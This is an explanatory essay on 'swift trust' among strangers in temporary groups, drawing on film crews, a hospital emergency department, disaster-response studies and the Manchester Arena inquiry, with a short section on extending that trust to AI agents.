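# How humans and AI agents form working trust without shared history

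## What is trust without shared history?

Swift trust is the trust that members of a temporary group extend to each other before they have any shared experience. On the first morning of a film shoot, for example, many of the crew have never met. The gaffer, who heads the lighting department, tells the grips, who rig the equipment, where to put the lamps. By noon, several heavy lamps hang over the spot where the actors will stand. The actors walk to their marks without looking up, even though nobody has asked the grips to show that they can fasten a safety cable.

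The term "swift trust" comes from the study of organisations. Meyerson, Weick and colleagues proposed it in *Swift Trust and Temporary Groups* (1996) to explain how temporary groups function. Researchers have since applied it to disaster response and to teams spread across several countries. People now face a similar problem when they hand work to an AI system they have never used.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

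People use the word "trust" for several things, and one can be present without the others. Later work on swift trust often uses the definition in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. The person who trusts expects the other party to do something that matters, and is willing to depend on them without being able to fully check or control what they do. Being vulnerable means having something to lose. The definition also requires another party, so a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather.

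Reliance is the act of depending on another party, while trust is an attitude toward them. In the model of Mayer and colleagues, a person relies on another party only if their trust exceeds the risk they see in the situation. So an actor may trust the grips completely and still refuse to stand under a lamp in a high wind. Another actor may think the grips careless but stand there anyway, because refusing would mean losing the part. Trust is hard to study because an observer can see only where the actors stand.

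Trustworthiness is the set of qualities that make another party safe to depend on. Mayer and colleagues compared more than twenty earlier accounts and reduced these qualities to ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill within a particular domain, so a firm may trust an excellent analyst with its figures but not with the first call to an important customer. Benevolence is a wish to do good to the particular person who trusts, apart from any profit in it. Integrity means keeping to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. Consistency alone is not enough, because someone who pursues profit at any cost may be perfectly consistent, and a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but neither gives anyone a reason to be vulnerable.

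Their worked example, a junior employee considering a mentor, shows how any of the three qualities can be missing. A mentor with great ability and a spotless reputation, but no attachment to the employee, might hear about a mistake and use it to help the company even if that hurts the employee. A kind mentor who does not understand the company might mention the mistake to the wrong people and do real harm. A manager who treats others badly but favours this employee leaves the employee wondering how long the favour will last.

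In this model, trust depends on how able, benevolent and honest the other party *seems*. A first-rate grip whom nobody in the business knows is trustworthy but untrusted, and a swindler relies on being trusted without deserving it. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the other party is for the task at hand, an idea widely used in research on machines. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes misuse, where people rely on a machine outside the conditions it depends on, from disuse, where they reject a machine that could have done the job. A driver who reads a newspaper while a lane-keeping system steers is misusing the system. Switching off a reliable collision warning out of general suspicion is disuse. More trust is therefore not always better. Mayer and colleagues responded to the question of whether one trusts somebody by asking "trust them to do what?", and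 calibration likewise holds only for a given task.

### Why temporary groups were a puzzle

On the older view, trust grows out of experience. A manager gives an employee a task that the manager's standing depends on. If the employee does it well, the manager thinks better of the employee and can assign a bigger task next. A failure has the opposite effect. Mayer and colleagues drew this as a feedback loop in which the outcome of one risk affects the judgement behind the next. *Swift trust* (Thompson, 2014), a review for Canada's defence research agency, compares the process to a helix, in which each rewarded risk leads to deeper trust and then to further risk.

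The account fits close friendships and long employment well enough, but it also implies that strangers should begin with little trust. *Individual Swift Trust and Knowledge-Based Trust* (Robert, Dennis and Hung, 2009) compares that prediction with earlier research on temporary teams and on virtual teams, whose members work together mainly through electronic media. That research had found high trust at the start, sometimes among people who would never meet in person.

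The older view offers a partial explanation. Mayer and colleagues allowed for a general propensity to trust, a stable trait that varies from person to person and operates before any information about the other party has arrived. But because propensity belongs to the person who trusts, it cannot explain why an actor lets the grips near the lamps and would object to a passer-by. Their account of integrity comes closer. They expected it to matter most at the beginning of a relationship, because people can learn about it from third parties, whereas benevolence shows itself only in dealings between the two people. Where even third-party information is lacking, they conceded that a person may have to accept the vulnerability first and learn from what follows. They likened this to blind faith, which a crew could not rely on every working day without a good deal of luck.

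Checking everyone instead of trusting them takes time, and a temporary group has very little. Thompson notes that people who lack trust spend much of their energy watching each other and protecting their own interests. Mayer and colleagues modeled only one person's trust in one other person and left mutual trust for later research, but on a film set everyone depends on several people at once, and those people depend on others in turn.

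### The 1996 theory

The chapter by Meyerson and colleagues is a theoretical argument that builds on Lawrence and Richard Goodman's 1976 work on temporary systems and offers propositions for others to test. It deals with temporary groups, which form for one task, last a limited time, and consist of people who have worked together little or not at all. Thompson drew up a fuller list of conditions from the chapter. The task is complex, unusual and important enough for an organisation to create a new group for it, and it has a clear goal and a deadline. The members bring different skills that they already have, and the task needs every one of them. Meyerson and colleagues argued that people in this setting must make quick judgements of trust using whatever information is available.

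In a passage that Thompson quotes, the chapter describes swift trust as "a collective presumption" that every member arrives with a rich and relevant history. Each of them learned the work somewhere else, and nobody needs to verify or negotiate that. This partly explains how a new film crew can trust its grips, because people on other sets have already gathered evidence of the grips' skill and the crew relies on their conclusion.

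Researchers call the result imported trust, and it comes mainly from roles. A person who hears that a stranger is the gaffer can infer what the stranger knows, will do next and has the authority to decide. Roderick Kramer, who co-wrote the 1996 chapter, later explained that people trust the individual less than they trust the system of expertise that trains role-holders and keeps them to the role. Everyone therefore needs to know who is responsible for what. The chapter proposes that trust falls when roles blur or people behave inconsistently. It also proposes that people come to trust each other faster when they deal with each other as role-holders than as personalities, which goes against the common advice to begin by getting acquainted. *Gaffers, Gofers, and Grips*, a study of film projects, found structured roles of this kind in use on set.

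Categories are a broader basis for trust than roles, and include a person's profession, industry customs, cultural cues and stereotypes. Kroeger, Racko and Burchell (2021), in *How to create trust quickly*, note that the chapter by Meyerson and colleagues says little about what counts as a category, and that later writers often don't distinguish categories from roles. They illustrate the difference with an engineer, whose role is the job assigned on a given project. The engineer's categories are degrees, certificates and professional memberships, which outside institutions award and which the engineer carries from project to project. Meyerson and colleagues considered sorting people by category important in temporary groups because it is fast, but its accuracy depends on the beliefs people hold about the category.

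If a respected leader has chosen each member, the members can also trust one another because they trust the leader's judgement. For example, someone who knows only the gaffer's reputation has some reason to trust the grips the gaffer hired.

A role or a certificate is evidence of skill, but hardly of a motive to use it well. Meyerson and colleagues find part of that motive in the small labour pool. If an industry hires from a limited set of people, most of whom know each other slightly or know someone who does, others will hear about a careless grip and stop offering work. The grip therefore has a reason to be careful, and others who know this have a reason to depend on the grip. Meyerson and colleagues proposed that trust develops faster as the pool gets smaller and its members become more vulnerable. Kroeger and colleagues call a good reputation the "shadow of the past" and use "shadow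 of the future" for the way expecting to meet again affects how people behave now.

This is in tension with the definition of the group. Thompson lists "little likelihood" of future work together among the conditions of swift trust, and objects to one of the chapter's examples, film directors who take the same experts from project to project, because after the first film those people are no longer strangers. The objection is fair to the example, but it weakens the mechanism less, provided one distinguishes the group from the pool its members come from. A particular crew may never work together again, but any two of its members may well meet again, and even if they don't, other people in the pool can hear how they behaved. The mechanism fails if the pool is so large or so anonymous that reputations don't spread.

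Imported trust has little effect unless people act on it before they have proof. The chapter says that they "act *as if* trust were in place", a phrase that Kroeger and colleagues quote. Acting this way can bring about the conduct that people are counting on. The gaffer hands over the rigging plan without first testing the grips. The grips can then do the job, and when they do, the gaffer has evidence that trusting them was right. Others see people working together without suspicion and take this as a sign that it is safe to do the same, an effect that psychologists call social proof.

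Some critics argue that swift trust is a way of managing risk and hardly counts as trust. Meyerson and colleagues themselves called it a pragmatic strategy for handling uncertainty. By Mayer and colleagues' definition, the criticism goes too far, because willingness to be vulnerable is trust whatever its grounds. The criticism is more convincing when people have no choice. A crew member who goes along because the schedule allows nothing else is relying on the others, perhaps without trusting them, and researchers who infer trust from smooth cooperation will miss the difference. Kroeger and colleagues repeat a similar complaint about laboratory games, where researchers tend to equate cooperation with trust.

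According to the chapter, swift trust is most likely when members depend on each other moderately. When they hardly depend on each other, they don't need trust. When they depend on each other too much, they have, in the chapter's words, "too little data for too high stakes". Hanging a lamp over an actor's head is a high-stakes job, so if film crews routinely trust each other to do it, they probably have better grounds than a newcomer to the set would guess.

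Team members extend early trust provisionally and adjust it as they see each other work. In an experiment by Robert and colleagues using descriptions of imaginary team members, trust depended mainly on people's own disposition and the other person's category at first, then on observed behaviour once there was enough of it. How well people adjust is less certain because, according to the 1996 chapter, busy people look for data that confirm their first impression. They have little time to dwell on small lapses, which makes swift trust sturdier than one might expect but also means they can overlook warning signs. People do notice a serious breach, and Thompson adds that trust is harder to repair than to form.

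The same quick sorting can produce swift distrust, suspicion formed just as fast and on equally little personal evidence. Thompson describes Canadian missions in Afghanistan in which soldiers met civilian officials from other departments and inferred from their youth that they lacked competence. The civilians reported that they had to prove themselves before the soldiers listened to their advice.

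Thompson also notes that the chapter does not rank its conditions or specify how long a group can last and still count as temporary. Later surveys and experiments have addressed the ranking. A six-month deployment is probably too long to count as temporary, but its first meeting or first week might qualify. *Swift Trust in Temporary Systems (2025)*, a systematic review, sorts the many kinds of team that researchers have since studied as temporary groups.

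### When one of the strangers is an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little step-by-step direction, often using tools or accounts. Its developer is the organisation that builds the agent or the model it runs on. AI agents raise the problem of the film set in two new forms.

The first case is a person who meets an unfamiliar agent. The owner of a small firm connects one to the company's mailbox and bank account and asks it to settle the month's invoices. The agent may pay a forged invoice before anyone looks. The owner has something to lose and cannot check every step, as the definition of trust requires. The definition fits less well in one respect, because Mayer and colleagues had in mind a party whom the truster perceives as acting of its own will, and people disagree about whether software does. Lee and See argue that people respond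 to technology socially, and that trust guides their reliance when a system is too complex, or the situation too unexpected, to understand completely. One can therefore study the owner's trust, and ask whether it is well calibrated, without first settling whether the agent has a will. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* treats such calibration as a central challenge now that AI agents are entering decisions that people make under time pressure.

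Benevolence is the hardest of the three components to apply to an AI agent. The mentor's benevolence was an attachment to one particular junior. For an agent, the closest question is often whose interests the developer built it to serve, and a friendly tone is poor evidence of that.

In the other case, both parties are agents, built by different developers. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent arrange a delivery without the buyer or seller watching. The seller's agent reports that the goods have left the warehouse, and the buyer's agent must either release the payment or ask for proof. Trust here is a disposition that shows in how much the agent accepts without checking and how much money, data or access it lets the other agent use. The term implies nothing about feelings.

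The 1996 theory could apply here because both agents have a role, as buyer and seller, but the buyer's agent may not know what to expect from an agent in the seller's role. A gaffer meeting a new grip can draw on years of work on other sets, where most grips knew how to hang a lamp. The buyer's agent has equivalent knowledge only if somebody has supplied it, through its training, its instructions or a standard that both developers follow.

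## How do film crews and hospital shifts let strangers work together?

A gaffer can direct a grip they have never met because a grip's job is much the same on every production. In *Gaffers, Gofers, and Grips* (2006), the organisational researcher Beth Bechky argues that this makes film projects far more stable than they look. A crew disbands after a few weeks or days, but its members take their roles to the next production and work out only the details on set. This role-based coordination, as researchers call it, doesn't require people to know each other's habits or weaknesses.

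Bechky studied film crews by joining them, mostly as a production assistant, which is a junior job. *Latitude or Latent Control?* (Bechky and Chung, 2018) lists the four productions she worked on in 2000 and 2001: a telephone company's commercial, a rap video, a horror film that cost about $2 million and a studio film that cost over $100 million. The crews ranged from 35 to 175 people. She kept pedestrians off street corners, copied scripts and fetched supplies, and wrote up her notes at the end of each day. On the horror film she rotated through wardrobe, lighting, sound and other departments, and listened in on each one by walkie-talkie. She was studying coordination, so her work is only indirect evidence about trust.

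### How a crew teaches its roles

A job description doesn't cover everything the sound department will need from a new camera assistant. Bechky found that crews fill such gaps as they work, by thanking people enthusiastically, admonishing them politely and joking about their roles. Bechky and Chung report an exchange on the horror film that seems to fit the second of these. After the first few takes of a scene, the sound mixer asked the second assistant camera operator whether she could "try to do marker every time". The marker is the board with the scene number that the assistant holds in front of the camera at the start of a shot, and other departments need it for their work. The mixer spoke up while the scene was still shooting and mentioned only what the job required, so the assistant could correct the problem on the next take and the mixer could keep relying on her.

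A joke can also teach people what a role involves. During a scene in Central Park with hundreds of extras, someone set a rubbish bin on fire, and a member of the location crew grabbed a water cooler and ran to put it out. The assistant location manager turned to the unit production manager, who runs the logistics of a shoot and hires most of the crew, and asked, "Don't you think they need a raise?" Everyone within earshot, including the manager who might hire them again, learned what a good location crew does.

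Such brief corrections are enough only for people who already know most of the job. Film workers learn the job by moving across productions and employers. Most start as general production assistants, then assist in a particular department such as sound or lighting, and join a union only after trying several roles. By the time they are senior, they have done some of the jobs around them. Crew members also have a reason to take correction well, because senior colleagues largely control hiring and promotion. Bechky and Chung found that poor work or a lack of initiative made the next job harder to get.

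Bechky's second condition is the closed, intense life of a shoot. She calls a film project a temporary "total institution", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for places such as barracks and ships, where the same people live and work together, cut off from everyone else. On a film set, this makes work highly visible. When the director of the horror film announced that a hallway needed candles, the boom operator, who holds the microphone, was not responsible for finding them but knew who was, and radioed for that person. Two colleagues passed the message on. The boom operator was then asked what size the candles should be, and answered. The head of the property department, who had overheard, sent someone to help.

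Knowing each other's work also helps crews when a plan fails. Bechky and Okhuysen (2011), in *Expecting the Unexpected?*, compared film crews with a police SWAT team. In one film case, a specialist camera operator did not turn up, so the head of the camera department questioned the other operators one by one and gave the job to the best qualified. *Stepping In and Out* (2021), an ethnography of two other film crews, also describes people coordinating through informal practices that seem to depart from the formal structure. Less detailed knowledge of roles may not help as much. Researchers writing on an LSE blog about police officers in temporary teams, some of whom knew each other only by name or face, report that coordinating by role was enough while an operation went as expected, but that a sudden change of mission was much harder to handle.

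### Film sets and a factory

Bechky also spent a year at EquipCo, the name she and Chung give to a company that builds machines other firms use to make computer chips. Its engineers designed a machine, its technicians built the prototypes and its assemblers built the finished product, and each group used drawings to pass instructions to the next. Managers told the assemblers to "build to the print", meaning exactly as drawn. But the drawings were often inaccurate and most assemblers found them hard to read, so they watched the technicians or copied a machine that a technician had already built.

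In both places, informal help kept production going. EquipCo's official process ignored it, whereas the film studios openly depended on it. A studio wanted daily reports on the schedule and budget but mostly let senior crew members decide how to shoot. Bechky and Chung attribute the contrast between the two workplaces partly to whether management acknowledged informal help and partly to the make-up of the workforce. The film crew was a single occupational community with shared standards and overlapping experience, while EquipCo had three occupational communities. EquipCo's engineers knew little about the assemblers' work and tended to regard the assemblers' knowledge as "tribal". Bechky recorded only one case of a technician becoming an engineer.

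EquipCo, unlike the film crews, had a permanent workforce, which fits poorly with the older view that trust grows mainly out of shared experience. People can work for the same firm and understand little of each other's jobs, while members of a film crew that met on Monday may understand a good deal because they have done those jobs elsewhere. The two settings also differ in pace, product and much else, so the comparison suggests that having done each other's jobs matters but doesn't isolate its effect.

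### An emergency department before and after

A hospital offers a closer comparison, because the same department can change how it groups people while keeping the same roles. In *Team Scaffolds* (2015), Valentine and Edmondson studied such a change in the emergency department of an American hospital they call City Hospital. The relevant roles are nurses, residents (junior doctors) and attendings (senior doctors who approve or change the residents' decisions). Their shifts start and end at different times, so the mix of people on duty changes constantly.

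Under the old system, a patient's chart went on a counter. Any free nurse could pick it up, do the nursing work and put it back. Then any free resident took it, and after that any free attending. This was meant to spare people from waiting for a particular colleague. But treating a patient takes a lot of back-and-forth discussion, and the system gave people no obvious partner for it. A doctor with six patients might share them with six different nurses. Staff said they often hadn't known who else was treating a patient, or where to find them. One nurse remembered having to cross the department "and be all timid" to speak to a doctor.

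The redesign divided the department into four pods. Each had its own beds, computers and supplies behind a counter, and typically a staff of three nurses, two residents and one attending. Arriving patients went to the pods in strict rotation, and each pod's staff shared responsibility for every patient in its queue. The department assigned people to pods more or less at random for each shift, and the entire staff of a pod could change within five hours. Valentine and Edmondson call this a team scaffold, meaning a fixed set of roles with a clear boundary and a shared task, which lets people act like a team even though the members keep changing. The researchers sometimes saw people introduce themselves after working together for an hour.

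Valentine and Edmondson observed the pods and interviewed staff six months after the change and again at one year, when they spoke to six attendings, six residents and eight nurses. Staff described setting priorities together, keeping each other informed, following up on late work and helping out. A nurse who heard that a patient needed only a blood pressure reading before going home would do that two-minute job before a 15-minute one. Nurses said they now felt entitled to ask where "my doctor" was. Trust among role-holders is easier when questions are easy to ask, and the pods seem to have made asking easier for the nurses, who had lower status.

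Correction didn't always work. One attending repeatedly asked a nurse for laboratory tests, but after two hours nothing had happened, the patient was in pain and everyone was getting angry. The boundary between pods also created rivalry, even though staff belonged to a pod for only a few hours. They compared queue lengths on their computers, joked about "Pod Wars" and worked faster when their own pod fell behind, but they became less willing to help a neighbouring pod that was struggling.

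Valentine and Edmondson warn that interviews held after the redesign are poor evidence of how the department worked before it. They also had the department's electronic records for six months before the redesign and twelve months after it. For each day, they linked any two staff members who had treated the same patient. The average staff member worked with about 17 colleagues a day under the old system and about 13 in the pods, where they shared slightly more patients with each colleague.

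Patients' average time in the department fell from 8.3 hours to 5.3, even though the number of patients rose from 251 to 321 a day. Valentine and Edmondson round this up slightly to a 40% improvement in throughput time. In their statistical model, working with fewer partners accounted for 38% of the pods' effect. They found no significant change in death rates or the other quality measures they checked, although deaths in the department were rare enough that a small change would be hard to detect.

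### What one hospital can show

City Hospital clearly improved, but it is harder to say how much of the improvement came from grouping people into pods. The redesign team also standardised the first nursing assessment, the discharge paperwork and the handling of laboratory tests, added colour-coded alerts for patients who had waited too long, and trained the whole staff. Valentine and Edmondson's model controls for the training period, a period of extra staffing and the trend before the change, but it cannot separate the effect of the pods from that of the new procedures and alerts introduced with them.

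The study also had no comparison hospital, and City Hospital's emergency department had been doing very badly. A national consortium that compares emergency departments considered it an outlier, and a tenth of its patients had been leaving without seeing anyone. A department doing that badly might gain from almost any serious reorganisation. Valentine and Edmondson say that a single site cannot support strong conclusions about performance.

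A pilot gives some reason to credit the redesign. A member of the redesign team said that a trial pod ran alongside the old system and, in its first three days, treated almost half of the department's patients with only 15 beds and a three-hour stay. A general improvement in the hospital would not explain that difference. But three days is a short time, and staff who know they are in a trial may try harder.

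Results from other kinds of work are also less impressive. Valentine and Edmondson cite a review of product development in which using teams of mixed specialists was moderately associated with faster work, but not with meeting goals. They suggest that pods suit emergency care because nurses and doctors have unusually clear roles, partly fixed by law or policy. Product developers have to combine their knowledge in less predictable ways, so a list of roles may help them less.

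The study's best-supported lesson for swift trust may be that well-defined roles were not enough. Nurses, residents and attendings at City Hospital had always had clear duties. But under the old system, a nurse often didn't know which resident was treating a patient, or whether that resident would notice a delay. The pods let nurses see this at a glance and gave nurses and residents a stake in the same queue. Film crews get something similar from working on one scene at a time, within sight or radio range of each other. In both places, people relied on defined roles and corrected each other as they went, and they worked together with little knowledge of each other as individuals.

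### Are they really strangers?

A simpler explanation is that these people can depend on each other because somebody has already screened out those who can't do the job. Nurses have to complete training and get hired before they treat patients. On film sets, Bechky and Chung say, reputation weeds out ineffective crew members. *From London to Los Angeles*, by Blair, Culkin and Randle, compares how freelance crew find work in the two cities and stresses the importance of social networks. According to the trade publication Below the Line (2024), anyone who has worked regularly for a decade will probably know some of the crew, especially in their own craft, even though the crew as a whole has never worked together.

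Much of the objection is right. Imported trust relies partly on selection, because people learn little about someone from a role that anyone can fill. Film sets don't show that job titles alone could make a random group of people dependable.

But selection cannot explain what changed at City Hospital. Valentine and Edmondson's model compared each staff member with themselves at other times, so the improvement does not simply reflect the arrival of better nurses and doctors. Staff also could not choose a pod full of colleagues they already trusted. Familiarity is harder to rule out, since they all worked for the same department. Still, 620 people worked there at some point during the study, and a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that an average pair shared patients on only a few days in eighteen months, though full-time staff must have met far more often. Selection may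 well explain why the old system worked at all.

Informal hiring on film sets also lets mistakes through. Bechky and Chung describe a second assistant director who refused to do certain tasks. Other crew members said he was known for causing trouble and wondered why the production manager had hired him again. Rhodes observes in *Tomorrow's talent* that crew recruitment in Britain has largely done without even semi-formal qualifications and has tolerated nepotism. Filming in England (2025) warns that informal hiring shuts out skilled people who lack connections. A place on a crew therefore reflects partly skill and partly connections, so someone still has to check the work itself, such as whether the camera assistant is using the marker.

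A proper test would put unselected people into the same role structure and see how they got on. None of these studies was designed to do that, but Bechky's fieldwork comes close by accident. She was a researcher, not a film worker, but she helped to operate lights and make props during the horror film's five-week shoot, where no union rules prevented it. So an outsider could become useful quickly in a junior role, with experienced people around her. Even so, an official at the Philadelphia film office had introduced her, and the production manager had approved her project. On the $100 million film, the New York production manager spent a month negotiating with the studio before Bechky could start.

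## How does trust form and fail between strangers in disaster response?

A film production chooses its crew, but people responding to a disaster have to work with whoever turns up, and many of them answer to different employers. A serious rail crash in Britain can bring together police, fire and ambulance crews, council staff and gas company engineers, whose organisations usually work separately. Many film workers have done some of the jobs around them, but few police officers have worked as paramedics.

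Waring, Alison and colleagues (2018), in *Information sharing in interteam responses to disaster*, describe how differences between emergency services complicate a joint response. Every service wants to save lives, but the police may also need to gather evidence in a place where firefighters and paramedics are trying to get casualties out. Services use different words for the same thing, and sometimes the same word for different things. British services also have three levels of command. Operational commanders manage the scene, tactical commanders set the limits for that work, and strategic commanders set the overall aims. In the exercise the researchers studied, each service sent news from the scene up its own radio channel to senior commanders, who then chose whether to share it with the other services.

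*Coopetition in Temporary Contexts*, by Schiffling, Hannibal and colleagues, describes how relief organisations responding to an earthquake or an epidemic abroad compete for donations, media attention and trucks, yet none can meet the need alone. The organisations also cannot choose who else works in the same area.

### Grounds for trust among relief workers

In *The application of "swift trust" to humanitarian logistics*, Tatham and Kovács (2010) applied swift trust theory to the networks that logisticians from many organisations form on the spot after a sudden disaster. Their model has five grounds for trust: information from third parties, a general disposition to trust, rules, categories and roles. For example, a logistician might trust a stranger's delivery estimate because a former colleague vouches for the stranger, because both follow the same procedures, or because the stranger runs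 a respected medical charity's warehouse.

Tatham and Kovács borrowed from an earlier account in which people first rely on such outward cues, then weigh each other's ability, integrity and benevolence, and eventually trust out of habit. They expected relief workers to depend mainly on these cues, because they have little time for anything else. Their model is theoretical, which left later researchers to find out whether relief workers really trust each other on these grounds.

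Qing and Goh (2018), in *An Empirical Investigation of Swift Trust in Humanitarian Logistics Operations*, surveyed humanitarian workers in Singapore, Indonesia and the Philippines and received 89 usable responses. Swift trust was associated with third-party certification, competence, similar procedures and similar organisational values. Where trust was higher, people shared information more openly but were no more likely to actively help each other. Both sharing and helping were associated with better coordination.

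The difference may arise because an organisation loses little by telling another how many tents it has, but if it lends its trucks, it may be unable to move the tents. The survey had only 89 responses, so it could also have missed a modest link between trust and help. A survey like this also cannot establish that trust led to openness. People may come to trust a partner *because* the partner shares information, and someone who remembers an operation fondly may rate trust, openness and coordination highly. Qing and Goh themselves call for better measures of the four grounds.

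When several organisations run an emergency from one operations centre, each sends a liaison officer to represent it and pass information in both directions. For *Role Clarity, Swift Trust and Multi-Agency Coordination*, Curnin, Owen and colleagues (2015) interviewed 32 of these officers in Australia, from emergency services and critical infrastructure organisations, in three strategic-level centres. The interviews suggested that role clarity was an important factor in whether the temporary organisations in these centres formed successfully.

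Curnin and colleagues say they empirically verified the impact of role clarity, but interviews can't do that. Experienced officers can explain how an unclear role gets in the way, and when many of them name the same problem, it is probably real. But nobody compared a centre that had clear roles with a similar one that lacked them, so the size of the effect is unknown. The before-and-after records from City Hospital are better evidence of the effect's size, despite their faults. Curnin's doctoral thesis, *Spanning boundaries to support effective multi-agency coordination in emergency management* (2015), added focus groups and direct observation of liaison officers during real bushfires. Observation depends less on memory, but it doesn't supply the missing comparison.

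### Swift distrust and cooperation between rivals

Schiffling and colleagues studied "coopetition", the business term for cooperating and competing at the same time, among relief organisations. They interviewed 48 people who worked in logistics, supply chains or operations for 18 organisations, whose budgets ranged from under $100,000 to over $1 billion. They also read what the organisations had published about working with others.

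One interviewee gave the example of two shipments bound for the Syrian city of Latakia, one from their own organisation and one from the World Food Programme. The two organisations could bid against each other for the same scarce trucks, or agree on a timetable and share them. Another interviewee recalled that refugees disliked a flour the World Food Programme was handing out and came to the interviewee's organisation instead. Its staff welcomed them and didn't tell the World Food Programme what was wrong with the flour. The same interviewee was trying to introduce a tool in Nigeria that would let organisations see each other's stock levels and pass on supplies before they expired.

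Swift distrust in disaster response often starts from the kind of group a stranger belongs to. Many relief organisations refuse to work with any military force because doing so would endanger their reputation for neutrality, and some avoid politically aligned charities for similar reasons. Their concern differs from that of the Canadian soldiers in Afghanistan, who assumed young civilians were incompetent. A relief organisation may think an army fully able to deliver its medicines and still be right to decline the offer, if accepting would lead armed groups to stop letting its doctors through.

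The interviewees also distrusted partners over ability and integrity, usually because of past incidents, such as shipments that came late or not at all. One interviewee said that a local logistics worker went to collect a new truck and that neither was seen again. People remembered such incidents at the next disaster, where they often met the same organisations. Schiffling and colleagues also call this swift distrust, which stretches the term because the judgement rests on experience. The term fits better when someone who was let down by one employee then suspects a new colleague from the same organisation.

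Their main finding is that trust and distrust can both support cooperation between rivals. They follow earlier theorists who argued that the two are not opposite ends of one scale. Trust concerns what a person hopes another party will do, and distrust concerns what the person fears it will do, so a person can have both at once. A charity might trust a local partner to care about the patients but expect it to deliver late. Its trust lets the joint work start, while its distrust leads it to take precautions, such as training the partner's staff, holding extra stock or limiting the possible damage to its own reputation.

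An interviewee from a medical organisation estimated that about 30% of its stock was a buffer, and blamed a lack of trust along the whole supply chain, including inside the organisation. The buffer keeps a clinic from running out when a truck is late, but it ties up money and warehouse space that relief organisations are short of. Schiffling and colleagues didn't compare how operations turned out with and without such precautions, so their evidence shows that people in the field found distrust useful, but not whether they distrusted the right partners by the right amount.

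They also propose necessity as a new basis for swift trust, because organisations often work together only because they have no alternative. But necessity is a reason to rely on a partner, not to trust one, and the extra stock suggests that many of these organisations relied on partners they did not fully trust.

Certification was associated with trust in the Southeast Asian survey, but Schiffling and colleagues' interviewees seldom relied on it. Relief organisations have few formal certificates to show each other, so certification may well help where it exists but still play a small part in the field.

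### What large exercises add

An exercise lets researchers watch people work together instead of asking them about it afterwards. Waring and colleagues observed a nine-hour national exercise in Britain with about 1,000 responders and 175 people playing casualties. In the scenario, a train had derailed and hit a building, several vehicles and power lines, and a bus had crashed into an adult learning centre. The researchers recorded nine meetings of senior commanders. Four academics and four emergency practitioners rated how clearly the agencies communicated and how well they built a shared picture of events.

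In their first meeting, the tactical commanders couldn't establish which vehicles were involved. They also didn't know enough about the hazards to realize who needed to attend, so the gas company wasn't at the first two meetings. At the third, about five hours into the exercise, its representative warned that buildings at the scene could still explode. A police commander called this the biggest risk raised in the meeting.

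Vocabulary also caused delays. At a strategic meeting, a police commander asked about "casualty reception", and colleagues answered about a casualty clearing station. The local council had already set up a reception centre for survivors but didn't mention it until ten minutes later, apparently because it hadn't realised that the commander was asking about it.

The observers' score for communication between tactical commanders fell from 68% of the maximum in the first three hours to 44% in the next three, then rose to 100% in the last period. The rise came as the main agencies' commanders decided to stay together between meetings. Strategic commanders held informal briefings before most of their meetings, and the one meeting without a briefing got poorer ratings. Both patterns suggest that being in the same place helps, although by the end everyone had also had more time to learn what was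 going on.

Waring and colleagues recommend that people explain why they want a piece of information and what their own agency does. The advice is sensible, but the recordings offer only mixed support for it. Commanders explained themselves most in some of the same meetings where jargon and confusion were worst. They may have been explaining because they were confused. If so, the number of explanations is weak evidence of whether explaining works.

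Researchers have also studied whether responders do better when they see themselves as one group rather than as separate police, fire and ambulance services. In *Exploring the relationship between shared identity and interoperability*, Davidson, Carter and colleagues (2023) put 24 current or former commanders into six groups, which met by video call to talk through two exercises, a flood at a primary school and a shooting at a restaurant. The commanders rated how strong a bond they felt with the others before the first exercise and after each one. After each exercise they also rated how well they had worked together.

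Commanders who felt a stronger bond after an exercise also thought it had gone better, with correlations of 0.47 for the first exercise and 0.52 for the second (1 would be a perfect correlation). But the bond they felt beforehand had no significant relation to how they later rated their joint work. Davidson and colleagues take this to mean that the identity people develop while working together is what matters. The results fit the reverse explanation equally well, that people feel closer after an exercise that seemed to go well. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show cause and effect, because they did not vary anyone's sense of identity, and that the sample was small for this analysis.

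The commanders also rated their joint work generously, with a median score of 6, where 4 was the midpoint, despite misunderstandings in some groups. In one group, a fire commander said that crews would go in once the scene was "clear", and the police answered that they wouldn't let firefighters near it yet. The ambulance commander had to ask what the police meant by "clear". In another group, police commanders didn't understand why three feet of floodwater was dangerous.

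Trust may have helped them clear up such misunderstandings. The ambulance commander said a good working relationship made it easier to challenge the police. One group attributed its trust to a round of introductions in which everyone gave their name and role. But 21 of the 24 commanders reported existing relationships, so the study is better evidence about people who know each other slightly than about complete strangers.

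### The Manchester Arena attack

On 22 May 2017, just after 22:30, a suicide bomber killed 22 people and physically injured another 237 at the end of a concert at Manchester Arena. The bomb went off in the City Room, a foyer between the arena and Victoria station. Five years earlier, Britain's emergency services had adopted joint principles, known as JESIP, under which commanders should meet in one place, use plain language, agree who leads, assess risks together and build a shared picture of events. The Manchester Arena Inquiry (2022) reconstructed that night from radio messages, CCTV and the testimony of those involved, and found that much of this had not happened.

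The services expected to meet in one place, but they never agreed where. At 22:50 the first paramedic to arrive asked the ambulance control room to send every ambulance to Hunts Bank, beside the station. A police officer told the same paramedic that crews should go to "the booking office". Meanwhile, a more senior paramedic told the control room to keep Manchester Central Fire Station as the meeting point. Ambulances gathered there, but the firefighters based there were driving to Philips Park fire station.

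The ambulance and fire services also depended on the police to tell them how dangerous the scene was. About 15 minutes after the explosion, the police declared Operation Plato, their plan for a suspected marauding gunman, because of reports of gunfire that turned out to be false. According to Hello Rayo's *Something went wrong with emergency response to arena attack, inquiry told*, the duty officer leading the initial police response did not inform either service. The inquiry's timeline shows that the ambulance service's tactical commander reached police headquarters at 23:12 but didn't hear about the declaration until 00:18. At 00:15 a fire officer asked the fire control room whether the police had declared Operation Plato, and staff there said no.

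A shared radio channel might have exposed the mistake sooner, but the control rooms did not have one running. It was 23:58 before police staff tried a proposed joint channel to find out who was listening.

People in the City Room heard sirens outside and understandably assumed that paramedics were about to come in. Only three ever did, and the first was the only paramedic there until 23:15. The others treated casualties on the station concourse, but the ambulance service did not explain this properly to the people waiting upstairs. Police officers, arena staff and members of the public carried the injured out on advertising boards, crowd barriers and tables.

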